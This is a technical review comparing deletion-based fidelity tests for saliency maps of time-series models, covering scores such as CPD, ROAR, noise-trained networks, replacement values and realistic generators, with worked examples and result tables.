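The two rows for Integrated Gradients are the clearest evidence for cancellation because they use the same relevance values. Ordering the points by signed relevance changed 14.5% of the predictions, while ordering them by absolute relevance changed only 2.6%, but the absolute order does better under CPD.

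Cancellation doesn't explain the whole table. CPD cannot be smaller than the difference between the first and last outputs, so ContraLSP's CPD of 0.013 means that its first 50 deletions, about 3% of the 1,536 readings in a record, hardly changed the prediction in either direction. In a separate test with 20% of readings deleted, ContraLSP's deletions lowered the predicted probability by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients. Part of the reversal between the old and new scores may therefore come from how many points each test deletes.

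Using CPP, Jang and colleagues found that points ranked low by Extrmask and ContraLSP could still affect the prediction considerably. They think these methods tend to give zero relevance to points that count against the predicted class.

### Does adding up the changes solve the problem?

For a model with two classes, CPD is twice the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probability as points are deleted. If the probability only falls, this sum equals the difference between its starting and final values, regardless of the order of deletion. CPD exceeds twice that difference only when the probability changes direction, so its usefulness depends on whether these reversals reflect real opposing evidence.

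A high CPD doesn't always mean that the network relied on the readings a map ranks first. For example, a network might treat a narrow spike as a sign of a fault. Overwriting one reading in a smooth stretch with zero creates such a spike, and the probability of "no fault" falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Overwriting the neighbouring readings widens the spike into a flat dip, and the probability returns to 0.9. The probability has moved by 0.4 in total and the CPD is 0.8, although the network may not have relied on any of the original readings. A map that ranks these readings first gets a better score because both the fall and the rise count towards it.

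Šimić and colleagues treat fluctuations in the output as a possible sign that the replacement values are unsuitable or the ranking is wrong, but the same fluctuations improve a map's CPD score. CPP doesn't correct this, because it tests the other end of the ranking.

The order in which genuine evidence is deleted can also inflate the score. Suppose a two-class model adds up evidence and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. Two points contribute +2 each and two contribute −2 each, so the total is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Deleting both positive points and then both negative ones moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.119, 0.018, 0.119 and back to 0.5, which gives a CPD of 1.93. Deleting positive and negative points alternately moves it from 0.5 to 0.119 and back twice, which gives a CPD of 3.05. All four points have the same absolute relevance, so the choice of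 how to break ties can raise the score by more than half.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and say that methods shouldn't use signs to manipulate the order. However, a method may still produce a favourable order by accident.

CPD also does not test direction. Both CPD and CPP rank points by absolute relevance, so reversing every sign in a map leaves the scores unchanged. A map that presented all the evidence for a patient's survival as evidence for death would score the same as the correct one. This is a serious limitation because Jang and colleagues want explanations to show in which direction each point moves the prediction.

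The replacement value also matters. On MIMIC-III, using averages instead of zeros lowered the CPD of Integrated Gradients from 0.342 to 0.172 and reduced TIMING's lead from 0.024 to 0.005. Even the larger lead was close to the standard error of each score. The comparison also doesn't include deletion in random order, so it doesn't show how much deletion alone changes the prediction.

CPD detects influence that a before-and-after comparison can miss, but a reader needs the curve and the result for a random order to interpret a high value. The degradation score is the better choice for a signed map if the direction of the evidence matters.

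### Accuracy and the model's own output

Some deletion tests measure the loss of accuracy, meaning how much less often the model gives the correct label. Accuracy depends on the correct labels as well as the model, so a faithful map can score badly. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "fault" for a healthy engine because of a burst of noise. A faithful map marks the noise. Deleting it changes the prediction to "no fault", so accuracy rises and the map's score falls. The map would score well on a test that measures the fall in the probability of "fault".

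Fidelity concerns the model's own output, whether or not the prediction is correct. The measure that Jang and colleagues call accuracy is the share of predictions that stay the same after deletion, so despite its name it doesn't use the true labels.

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa use the true labels in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*. They plot the loss of accuracy against the strength of the changes to heartbeat recordings and present the area under this curve, which they call AUC-PALM, as a measure of fidelity. Its maximum is 1. Comparing predictions with the true labels instead of the original predictions makes little difference for their classifier, which labelled 98% of the test recordings correctly. The share of correct predictions after deletion can therefore differ from the share of unchanged predictions by at most two percentage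 points. For one of the networks that Baer and colleagues trained, which had a test accuracy of 71.6%, the two shares could differ by up to 28 points.

*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of electrocardiogram classifiers, reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen recording with the condition above one without it. Altering 30% of the input lowered the AUROC to about 0.50 for points marked by SmoothGrad and to 0.92 for those marked by GradCAM. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so SmoothGrad found points that the classifiers needed to tell patients apart. The AUROC has a related limitation, because it depends only on how the model ranks the recordings and would stay the same if deletion lowered every patient's probability without changing their order.

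*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses a score that is further from measuring fidelity. Its framework alters the marked points and measures how much accuracy falls in a committee of separately trained "referee" classifiers. This can show whether the points are useful for the task in general, but not whether the explained model used them. A faithful map of a model that relies on different points from the referees would therefore score badly.

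### Scores for forecasts

A forecasting model has no class probability to track, so a deletion test can measure how much the forecast changes instead. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) applied this test to a model that forecasts 72 future steps from the previous 512. Its maps rank the most recent 128 steps separately for each future step, because different readings may affect the forecasts for the next hour and the next day.

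For each future step, the test replaces the k most relevant past steps with the average value of their channel. It calculates the absolute change Δ in the forecast ŷ and counts a pass if

Δ / (|ŷ| + ε) ≥ α and Δ ≥ γ × Δ_control

The first condition is that the change is large enough relative to the forecast, with a small number ε to avoid division by zero. The second is that the change is more than γ times a control, where γ is greater than 1 and the control comes from deleting random and low-ranked steps. The pass rate is the percentage of future steps that meet both conditions, and higher is better.

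Li and colleagues also calculate an AOPC, the average change in the forecast as more of the top-ranked steps are removed. The Gap is this AOPC minus the AOPC for the lowest-ranked steps, and is the forecasting counterpart of the degradation score. Higher is better for both, but neither has a fixed upper limit because forecasts have no natural maximum.

Results on two of the paper's four data sets show why the Gap is useful. ETTh1 contains industrial measurements. Semantic flow, the paper's own method, tracks changes in the model's internal representation as the input window moves forward.

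| Data | Method | Pass rate (%) | AOPC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Random | 13.9 | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| ETTh1 | Attention | 21.8 | 0.229 | −0.087 |
| ETTh1 | Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 0.277 | 0.193 |
| ETTh1 | TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 0.393 | 0.343 |
| ETTh1 | Semantic flow | 99.1 | 0.442 | 0.392 |
| Weather | Random | 7.4 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Weather | Attention | 54.2 | 0.092 | −0.005 |
| Weather | Integrated Gradients | 48.5 | 0.067 | 0.048 |
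| Weather | TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 0.071 | 0.060 |
| Weather | Semantic flow | 96.3 | 0.160 | 0.145 |

On the weather data, the attention weights have a higher AOPC than Integrated Gradients and TimeSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP to sequences. But attention's Gap is slightly negative, so deleting the steps with the lowest attention changed the forecast just as much. On ETTh1, deleting the lowest-ranked steps changed the forecast more than deleting the highest-ranked ones (0.316 against 0.229), and both scores are well above the 0.115 for random deletion. They may exceed the random score because attention gives neighbouring steps similar ranks, and deleting a whole stretch changes the forecast more than deleting the same number of scattered steps.

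The pass rate is harder to interpret. On the weather data, attention passes more often than Integrated Gradients even though attention's Gap is negative. This could happen if the control averages the small effect of random deletions with the larger effect of low-ranked ones. Li and colleagues don't give values for k, α or γ, so readers can't check this from the published description. Dividing by the forecast also makes the first condition easy to meet when the forecast is close to zero.

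Cancellation can also occur in forecasting. If one past reading raises the forecast and another lowers it by the same amount, deleting both leaves the forecast unchanged. Summing the absolute changes would reveal both effects, but with the same risk of rewarding swings caused by the deletions themselves.

The table below compares these scores with the top AUC and F1-style score. "Output" means the model's own output. Scores that depend on sign require a saliency map with signed values.

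| Score | Deletes or keeps | Order | Measures | Does sign matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top AUC | Deletes positive points | Most relevant first | Area under the normalised score drop | Yes |
| F1-style score | Deletes positive points | Both orders, separately | Combination of two areas | Yes |
| AUC-Difference | Deletes in one run, restores in the other | Most relevant first in both | Difference between two areas under the probability | Yes |
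| AOPCR | Deletes up to 50% in blocks of 5% | Most relevant first, and random | Average fall in output beyond that of random orders | Yes |
| Degradation score | Deletes some or all points | Both orders, separately | Average gap between the probabilities | Yes |
| Decaying Degradation Score | Deletes some or all points | Both orders, separately | The same gap, with more weight on early deletions | Yes |
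| CPD | Deletes K points one by one | Highest absolute relevance first | Sum of absolute changes in all class probabilities | No |
| CPP | Deletes K points one by one | Lowest absolute relevance first | Sum of absolute changes in all class probabilities | No |
| AUC-PALM | Alters points by an amount that depends on relevance | No fixed order; the changes grow stronger | Loss of accuracy against true labels | Depends on the version |
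| Forecast pass rate | Deletes k past steps at once | Top-ranked, with random and low-ranked controls | Share of future steps whose forecast changes enough | Only through the ranking |
| Forecast AOPC and Gap | Deletes past steps progressively | Top-ranked first; the Gap also uses lowest-ranked first | Average change in the forecast | Only through the ranking |

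## Does the score fall because information was removed or because the input became unnatural?

Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to deletion tests on photographs also applies to time series. Replacing every tenth reading of a smooth heartbeat with a random value creates small spikes that no heart produces. A network trained only on smooth beats may then become less confident, even if it never used the replaced readings. Researchers call this mismatch between training and test inputs a distribution shift.

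The shift can bias comparisons between maps because its size depends on which points each map marks. Suppose two maps each mark 20 points that the network ignores. One marks a continuous stretch where the trace is flat and close to zero, and the other marks points scattered over the whole beat. If the test replaces the marked points with zeros, deleting the first map's points barely changes the trace, while deleting the second map's points cuts notches all over it. If the notches lower the network's output, the second map gets the better score, although both maps are equally wrong.

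The shift can also hide a real loss of information, for example when the replacement values themselves look like a fault.

### Deleting, retraining and testing again

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy for image classifiers. ROAR deletes the pixels that a saliency map marks as most important from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the modified training images, and measures how much worse this network does on the modified test images. Modified images are no longer unnatural to the network because it was trained on them, so a drop in performance should mean that the deleted pixels held information about the class.

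Turbé and colleagues object that the network retrained for ROAR isn't the one the maps were meant to explain. They cite research suggesting that two networks end up similar only if their training data come from the same distribution, and ROAR changes that distribution on purpose. In their view, ROAR mainly measures a property of the data, namely how much of the information about the class is redundant.

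ROAR can penalise a faithful map. Suppose an engine's vibration and temperature both change before a fault, but the original network uses only the vibration. A faithful map marks the vibration readings. After ROAR deletes those readings and trains a new network, the new network learns to use the temperature and detects just as many faults. The score doesn't drop, so the faithful map looks no better than one that marked irrelevant readings.

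The positions of the deleted points can also reveal the class. If the maps for "fault" mostly mark early readings and the maps for "no fault" mostly mark late ones, the new network can tell the classes apart by where the gaps are. Its performance may then stay high even though the deleted readings were essential to the original network.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Turbé and colleagues compare six explanation methods at eleven levels of deletion. Doing this with ROAR would require training 66 new networks for each combination of network type and data set, or 594 for all nine combinations, and these counts cover only the deletions that start with the most relevant points.

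### Training with noise from the start

Turbé and colleagues instead use a single network throughout, but prepare it for the test while they train it. A network learns from small batches of recordings, and in each batch they overwrite part of every series with noise. Two random numbers, drawn anew for each batch, control the damage:

- the share of the series to overwrite, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80%;
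- the length of each block of consecutive noisy steps, which ranges from 1 to 7.

The noise is the same standard normal noise as in the deletion test, and it has the same mean and spread as the rescaled recordings.

The technique resembles data augmentation, in which developers make image classifiers more accurate and robust by training them on randomly cropped pictures. Here the only purpose is to make damaged recordings normal inputs for the model.

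Turbé and colleagues used saliency maps to choose both settings. They based the block lengths on how many consecutive steps typically had a relevance above the median of the positive values, and they set the limit at 80% because their maps rarely gave positive relevance to more than 80% of the points. These settings may not suit other data or other explanation methods. The Saliency method, for example, can give every point positive relevance, so testing its maps would involve deleting up to 100% of a recording, more than was ever deleted in training.

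They conclude that the remaining drop cannot come from a distribution shift and must fully reflect a loss of information.

There is a good theoretical argument for training a network on randomly damaged recordings. It should learn to estimate how likely each class is given the remaining readings. If the noise has destroyed all the evidence, its best estimate is how common each class is. For such a network, the drop in probability measures how much less the remaining readings support the class. A network trained only on intact recordings has not learned to handle missing evidence, so its response to a damaged one could be almost anything.

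### Random noise and targeted deletion

Even so, the conclusion is too strong. Training damages a recording at random positions, while the test damages it where the saliency map is highest, so the patterns of damage can be very different.

Suppose a recording has 200 steps and one channel, and training overwrites 10% of it with noise in four blocks of five steps. If the blocks can occupy 40 fixed positions, there are 91,390 ways to place them, and only 37 of these, about one in 2,500, form one unbroken stretch of 20 noisy steps. The test overwrites exactly such a stretch if a map marks one compact region of 20 steps. The real training procedure varies the share overwritten and the block length, so long noisy stretches occur more often when the share is high. But then most of the recording is noise, whereas the test may leave everything outside the stretch intact.

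Training with noise makes the test inputs much less unusual, but it can't guarantee that they are as typical as the training inputs. Every pattern of damage up to the 80% limit could occur in training. An ideal network would learn the right response to all of them, but a real one learns from a limited number of examples and may respond badly to rare patterns.

This argument is based on how the procedure works and doesn't show how large the remaining effect is. It does suggest a weakness in the usual control, the random map. A random map scatters its deletions, much like the noise in training, while Shapley Value Sampling produces compact maps, at least in the ECG example. Some of the method's lead over the random map could therefore come from the shape of the deleted region. One could check this by shifting each map along the recording by a random amount and rerunning the test, which would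 keep the shape of the deletions but break their connection to the evidence. If the shifted maps scored nearly as well as the originals, the shape would explain most of the score.

The remedy also has to be in place before training begins. A hospital that buys an ECG classifier can't use the remedy to check that classifier's saliency maps unless the manufacturer trained it with the right kind of noise. The hospital could train its own version with noise, but it would then be testing a different network. Turbé and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR.

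Fine-tuning, or briefly continuing to train the existing network on damaged recordings, would probably change it less. The hospital could then compare the original and fine-tuned networks' outputs on intact recordings. A large difference would rule out the test, but close agreement wouldn't prove that both networks rely on the same readings.

Training with noise may also change what a network learns. If parts of the evidence are often missing, a network does better when it uses several clues instead of one. Turbé and colleagues ranked explanation methods on networks trained this way, so their rankings may not hold for networks trained without noise.

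### How much the replacement value matters

Even when the network is already trained, an evaluator can choose which values replace the deleted points. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) tested how much this choice matters. It applied seven explanation methods to small convolutional networks on three public data sets and scored the maps with 16 kinds of replacement. Nine of these change single points, and seven change whole stretches a tenth as long as the recording. The new values include zeros, means, the highest and lowest values in the data, random values, and values too high or too low to belong to the data.

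They deleted the most relevant 1% of points, extended the deletion in steps to the top 75%, and counted how many recordings changed predicted class along the way. More changes mean a better score. The table shows seven of the 48 combinations of data set and replacement. FordA has 3,601 recordings, FordB 3,636 and ElectricDevices 8,926.

| Data | Replacement | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Occlusion | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP |
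|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zeros, single points | 1744 | 1746 | 1743 | 2029 | 1746 | 1744 | 1743 |
| FordA | Too low, stretches | 2088 | 1768 | 1804 | 1639 | 1876 | 1870 | 2049 |
| FordB | Zeros, stretches | 3425 | 2903 | 2558 | 1557 | 2535 | 2328 | 3472 |
| FordB | Too high, stretches | 1904 | 1039 | 1009 | 461 | 1719 | 1306 | 1919 |
| ElectricDevices | Zeros, single points | 7227 | 8566 | 8782 | 5249 | 8100 | 7959 | 7944 |
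| ElectricDevices | Highest value in the data, single points | 8627 | 8844 | 8884 | 5606 | 8861 | 8591 | 8906 |
| ElectricDevices | Too low, single points | 8261 | 7926 | 7955 | 5581 | 8096 | 7791 | 7893 |

On FordA, Occlusion is clearly the best method when single points are replaced with zeros and clearly the worst when stretches are replaced with very low values. Occlusion measures relevance by overwriting parts of the recording, usually with zeros, so it probably benefits from a test that does the same. On FordB, the scores vary a great deal, with the count for Integrated Gradients falling from 2,903 to 1,039, but the ranking is more stable. KernelSHAP and Saliency lead in both rows, and Occlusion is last in both.

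The winner changes most often on ElectricDevices. The results for zeros and for the recording's own mean are identical, presumably because the recordings are standardised to a mean of zero, so only 14 tests are distinct. DeepLIFT comes first in five of them, Integrated Gradients in three, KernelSHAP in two, and Saliency in the four that use values outside the normal range.

A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose the model's score for a class is 2a + b, and a recording has a = 0.5 and b = 3. Replacing a with zero lowers the score by 1, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 3, so b is the more important reading. If the replacement is −10 instead, the score falls by 21 for a and 13 for b, so a is more important. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives a and b relevances of 1 and 3, which matches the order from the test with zeros. Saliency, which uses the plain gradient,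 gives them 2 and 1, which matches the order from the test with −10.

Both maps describe this model correctly. The formula also works the same way for every input, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the disagreement. Even if we eliminated distribution shift, we would still have to decide what to compare a reading with.

A recording adds the same amount to these counts whether its class changes after 1% of the points are replaced or after 75%. There is also no comparison with replacing points in random order. Schlegel and Keim note that the very low values, which gave the highest counts on FordA, often changed the class only after many points had been replaced. They compare this to an adversarial attack, an input designed to make a network fail, and doubt that it reveals much about how the network normally reaches its decisions.

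They advise using several kinds of replacement and combining the results, but the combined result still depends on which replacements are included. Leaving out the replacement values outside the normal range would remove all of Saliency's wins on ElectricDevices.

### Removing a measurement or making it normal

Intensive-care records consist of separate measurements taken at irregular times, and some networks process them as a list of events. An evaluator can then delete an event without replacing it, which is not possible with most time series.

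In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared this with two kinds of replacement. One replaces a value with the median of the same variable over the training patients. The other uses the patient's nearest measurement of that variable in time, so a heart rate at noon might be replaced with the one from 11 a.m. They used two hospital databases, three prediction tasks (death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days) and five networks. Their score is an AOPC.

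These are the averages over tasks and databases for a Transformer that reads each measurement as one of a fixed set of value ranges:

| Method | Event deleted | Median of all patients | Patient's nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

TI-SAE, the paper's own method, learns recurring clinical patterns from the network's internal activity and selects the ones that drive a prediction. The attention weights do much better than Integrated Gradients when events are deleted, but worse with either kind of replacement. The differences are several times larger than the standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006, except for the small one in the last column.

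Doctors tend to order a blood test when they are worried, so a network can use the presence of a test, as well as its result, as information about the patient. Deleting the event removes both, while replacing the result with the median makes it look ordinary but leaves the test in the record. Attention's high score for deletion could mean that its top-ranked events affect the network's output partly because they are present.

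Integrated Gradients does best in the test that resembles its own calculation. Yeo and colleagues used each variable's median as the reference for Integrated Gradients, and the second test replaces values with the same median. With that replacement, Integrated Gradients has the highest score on three of the five networks and is within 0.002 of the highest on the other two. They also tried an empty reference but kept the median because it gave better fidelity scores, so the test influenced the maps it was later used to evaluate.

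The random row shows that replacing the values of randomly chosen events with the median lowers the prediction more than deleting those events does, on all five networks. If a replacement only removed information, it should do no more damage than deletion. The median probably adds information of its own. A typical blood pressure, for example, is evidence that the patient is fairly well, so it will lower a network's prediction of death.

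The choice of test also affects the paper's main claim. Yeo and colleagues treat replacement with the patient's nearest value as the primary test because they consider it the most realistic. TI-SAE comes first on four of the five networks in that test, but on only two when events are deleted and one when the median replaces them. Some competitors' scores are harder to compare across tests. On one network, for example, DynaMask drops from 0.252 with deletion to 0.034 with the nearest value, but Yeo and colleagues rebuilt its maps to match each test, so both the maps and the test changed.

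Replacing a measurement with the nearest one in time keeps the input realistic, but it can leave the evidence in place. If a patient's lactate has been dangerously high for hours, replacing one high measurement with the previous one changes almost nothing. The test therefore mostly detects events that differ from those around them, and it may miss a steady abnormality that the network relies on heavily.

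### Generating a realistic replacement

A more ambitious approach generates a new segment that fits into the recording. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole regions, such as the main spike of a heartbeat. Its generator takes features such as level, slope and peak height from a pool of other recordings, then draws a random smooth curve that has those features and joins the readings on either side.

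Their explanation method, also called GRAIL, calculates relevance by regenerating regions in this way and observing how the network's output changes. To compare it with twelve other methods, they ran every map through two tests. One test replaces a region with a realistic new version from the generator, and the other replaces it with a neutral splice that isn't meant to look realistic. The score is the rank correlation between the regions' relevance and the network's response when the test replaces them. It is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

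| Method | Synthetic, realistic | Synthetic, neutral | ECG, realistic | ECG, neutral | FordA, realistic | FordA, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 |
| WindowSHAP (dynamic) | −0.268 | 0.553 | 0.646 | 0.517 | −0.019 | 0.406 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 |

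On the synthetic data, all twelve competing methods have negative scores in the realistic test and positive scores in the neutral one, while GRAIL has a positive score in the realistic test and a negative score in the neutral one. The samples are small (30 synthetic recordings, 100 heartbeats and 24 recordings from FordA), but the differences on the synthetic data are far too large to be due to chance.

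A method that calculates relevance with a fixed replacement does well when the test uses a similar one, which Menadjiev and colleagues call "teaching to the test". GRAIL likewise does best in the test that uses its own generator. They therefore report both scores for every method and say that faithfulness depends on how a test removes evidence.

The results don't support the claim in the paper's overview that GRAIL still wins on real data in the neutral test. On the heartbeats, eight of the twelve competitors score higher than GRAIL's 0.374, and on FordA all twelve score higher than GRAIL. The paper's more detailed comparison covers only two competitors on the heartbeats, and GRAIL beats one and narrowly loses to the other.

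Whether the realistic test is the more trustworthy one depends on the generator. The synthetic recordings have a background of independent random values, but the generator draws smooth curves, which are themselves unnatural in that background. Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much the statistics of regenerated regions differ from those of the originals, and the distance was 2.24 for the synthetic data and only 0.36 for the heartbeats. The two tests therefore disagree most on the synthetic data, where the "realistic" replacement is a poor imitation. On the heartbeats, where the imitation is much better, every method has a positive score in both tests.

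Even for the heartbeats, the generated regions don't vary over the same range as real ones. The paper reports this and adds that high fidelity scores are weak evidence that a generator is good.

Changing the generator also changes the scores. On synthetic data, GRAIL with its standard generator scores 0.662 in the realistic test and −0.092 in the neutral one. With a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples, the scores are 0.610 and 0.335. With a diffusion model, which turns noise into a plausible region step by step, they are 0.430 and 0.439, although this version used far fewer samples to estimate relevance. GRAIL also uses the generator to build its maps, so these differences reflect changes in both the maps and the replacements.

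The class from which the generator takes its features made little difference to the score. On the heartbeats, features from recordings of the predicted class gave a score of 0.696, and features from another class gave 0.669. On the synthetic data, the scores were 0.626 and 0.638. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that this choice affects the meaning of an explanation more than its score. The finding may not carry over to AUC scores. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the regions, but an AUC also depends on how far the output falls, and features from another class can lower the output further by adding evidence for that class.

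A better generator wouldn't solve every problem. The more accurately it predicts a missing region from the rest of the recording, the more closely the replacement resembles the original. The network's output then hardly changes, even if the network relied completely on that region.

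## What happens when time steps are redundant or act together?

A deletion test could misjudge a map even if replacing a point did nothing but remove its information. Deletion tests whether the marked points are necessary for the prediction, while retention tests whether they are sufficient on their own. If every point adds a fixed amount to the output, the two tests agree, because deletion removes exactly what retention keeps. They can disagree when the effect of one point depends on which others are present.

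### Two bumps

Suppose a series of 20 time steps is flat except for two bumps, A and B, each four steps long. A model gives "fault" a probability of 0.9 if the required evidence is present and 0.1 if it isn't. A bump disappears only when the test has replaced all four of its steps. When the evidence is lost, the normalised score drop is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.889.

Suppose either bump, A or B, is enough to keep the model's output at 0.9. If a map marks only A, deleting A changes nothing because B is still there, so the top AUC is 0. Yet keeping A and replacing everything else leaves the output at 0.9. If a map marks both bumps, the output falls at the eighth deletion, when 40% of the series has been deleted, so the top AUC is 0.6 × 0.889 = 0.533.

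Suppose the model needs both bumps. Deleting A alone destroys the prediction, so a map that marks only A has a top AUC of 0.8 × 0.889 = 0.711. A map that marks both bumps and ranks A first gets the same score, because the output has already reached 0.1 before the test deletes any of B.

| The model needs | The map marks | Top AUC | Output when only the marked points remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either bump | A | 0 | 0.9 |
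| Either bump | A and B | 0.533 | 0.9 |
| Both bumps | A | 0.711 | 0.1 |
| Both bumps | A and B, with A first | 0.711 | 0.9 |

(These areas treat each fall as a vertical step. Joining single deletions with sloping lines would add 0.022 to every score except the zero.)

When the model needs both bumps, a less complete map can get a higher top AUC. A map that marks all eight steps but alternates between A and B scores only 0.578, because neither bump disappears until the seventh deletion.

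The degradation score does better here. For either model, it is 0.48 for a map that ranks A first, B next and the flat steps last, and 0 for a map that puts A at the top and B at the very bottom. With the second map, if either bump is enough, the output stays at 0.9 in both deletion orders until the last step is deleted, whereas if the model needs both bumps, the output falls after four deletions in either order. Readers can't tell from the zero alone whether A was sufficient but unnecessary or necessary but insufficient, so it helps to publish both curves.

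*TimeREISE* (2022), which introduces an explanation method for time series, reports the areas under the deletion and insertion curves separately for each data set. Its insertion test starts from a series of mean values.

Redundancy also affects comparisons between networks. Ismail and colleagues point out that when masking the marked features doesn't lower accuracy, the map may be wrong, or too little may have been removed to make the model fail. Some architectures use more of the available evidence than others, which they consider a possible advantage in time series. A faithful map of such a network could get a low deletion score because the remaining evidence is enough to maintain the network's accuracy. They therefore advise against comparing explanation methods by loss of accuracy alone.

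### When neighbours fill the gap

Two distant bumps are an extreme case. Redundancy between neighbouring readings is far more common, and a standard model of a smooth series gives an idea of how strong it can be. Suppose each reading depends on the past only through the reading just before it, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95. If a test deletes some readings, the share of a deleted reading's variance that the surviving ones can still predict is

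2r² / (1 + r²), with r = 0.95^d

where d is the distance to the nearest surviving reading on each side. For a single deleted reading, d is 1 and the share is 95%. For the middle of a deleted stretch of nine readings it is 75%, and for the middle of a stretch of 39 it is 23%.

A network can benefit from this redundancy without reconstructing the missing value. If a filter averages a dozen readings, removing one barely changes its output. So deleting the readings that a map marks can cause almost no drop, even if the network relies on them, when the marked readings are scattered and the ones in between remain. This can happen even when all the evidence supports the same prediction. Deleting opposing evidence together can also hide its effect, because the changes offset each other.

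This is why some evaluations alter whole segments, as Schlegel and colleagues did when they reversed or averaged stretches of a recording. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) goes further and deletes the units its classifier works with. The classifier divides a recording into patches and describes each one by how strongly it belongs to each of a set of learned concepts. The test ranks the patches and replaces their descriptions one by one with zeros, equal weights for all concepts, or the average description at that position in the training data. If a method assigns relevance to single time steps, the test averages the relevance over each patch.

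But a segment has to match the evidence the model uses. In the two-bump series, a four-step window that covers half of A and two flat steps destroys neither bump, and a window that covers all of A still has no effect if B alone is enough for the prediction. Sometimes no stretch of time is the right unit to delete. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) found that deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed a network's heart-rate estimate by 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points.

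### Relevance in chunks

Serramazza and colleagues tested how much larger units change the scores. They divided each channel into equal chunks, used the explanation method to calculate one relevance value per chunk, and assigned that value to every point in the chunk. They averaged the results for 5, 10, 15 and 20 chunks per channel. The chunks are introduced when the explanation method makes the map, although Baer and colleagues describe the study as replacing values in chunks. The deletion test still deletes whole chunks, because its published formula deletes all points above a cut-off and the points in a chunk have equal relevance.

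The approach works only for methods that calculate relevance by replacing parts of the input, since those can replace a whole chunk at once. The simplest is Feature Ablation, which replaces one unit at a time and takes the change in output as that unit's relevance. In the two-bump series, it gives each individual step a relevance of zero, even if the model needs both bumps, because replacing one step leaves three steps of the bump in place. With chunks that match the bumps, it gives A and B a relevance of 0.8 each when the model needs both. If either bump is enough, it still gives both zero.

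The table shows the highest AUCs on the study's synthetic data, which has eight channels of 500 steps each. ConvTran is a Transformer, MiniRocket classifies recordings with a large set of fixed filters, and dResNet is a version of ResNet that also compares channels in different orders.

| Classifier | Shapley Value Sampling, points | Shapley Value Sampling, chunks | Feature Ablation, points | Feature Ablation, chunks | Random, points | Random, chunks |
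|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.619 | 0.594 | 0.433 | 0.260 |
| MiniRocket | 0.421 | 0.674 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.402 | 0.255 |
| ResNet | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 0.172 |
| dResNet | 0.416 | 0.657 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.391 | 0.172 |

Shapley Value Sampling gains most from chunking. With single points it is barely better than chance on MiniRocket and dResNet, but with chunks it is far better on all four classifiers. Serramazza and colleagues attribute the weak point-by-point maps to the number of values to estimate, which is 4,000 per recording. Chunks reduce this to between 40 and 160. They also shorten the calculation, from 53 hours to about seven minutes on dResNet.

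Feature Ablation's lead over the random map grows even on the three classifiers where it seems to gain nothing. On ResNet, for example, the lead rises from 0.286 to 0.410 although its score falls.

In the random columns, scattered deletions do more damage than deleting whole chunks on all four classifiers. This is surprising because neighbours can fill in for scattered deleted points, so something else must have outweighed that redundancy in this experiment. (The random map presumably also had one relevance per chunk in the chunk experiment, since its score would otherwise have stayed about the same.) One likely reason is that scattered replacements cut up the waves in every part of the recording, while a few random chunks often miss the 100 steps that determine the class. The classifiers had also not trained on damaged recordings, so the cuts themselves may have disrupted their predictions.

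Results on recordings of human movement are less clear. For jumps measured with an accelerometer, chunks slightly lowered the top AUC of Shapley Value Sampling on three classifiers and raised it on dResNet. For a weightlifting exercise, chunks raised the top AUC from 0.583 to 0.641 on ResNet and from 0.400 to 0.519 on dResNet, but lowered it on the other two classifiers. Chunks probably help most when a recording has too many points for the method to estimate each point's importance well. The weightlifting recordings have 1,288 points, about a third as many as the synthetic ones.

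### Averaging over replacement values

Serramazza and colleagues also replaced the single noise distribution of Turbé and colleagues with up to six options: standard normal noise, zeros, and a mean and matched noise, each computed either for each time step or for the whole data set. They kept an option only if the highest AUC among the explanation methods was at least 15% higher than the random map's, then averaged the scores from the options they kept.

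With standard normal noise alone, the methods scored almost the same on the synthetic data, but after the change their scores differed clearly. However, the rule had discarded all three kinds of noise and kept only zeros and the two means. The synthetic recordings consist of waves that swing around zero, so these three options probably give nearly the same replacement value, and their results were almost identical. Averaging them therefore offers little protection against a poor choice of replacement value on these data.

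On the weightlifting data, the rule discarded only one kind of noise, and two of the remaining options usually ranked different methods first. For ConvTran, three options gave three different top methods, all well ahead of the random map. Averaging produces a single ranking, but Serramazza and colleagues say it only mitigates the problem.

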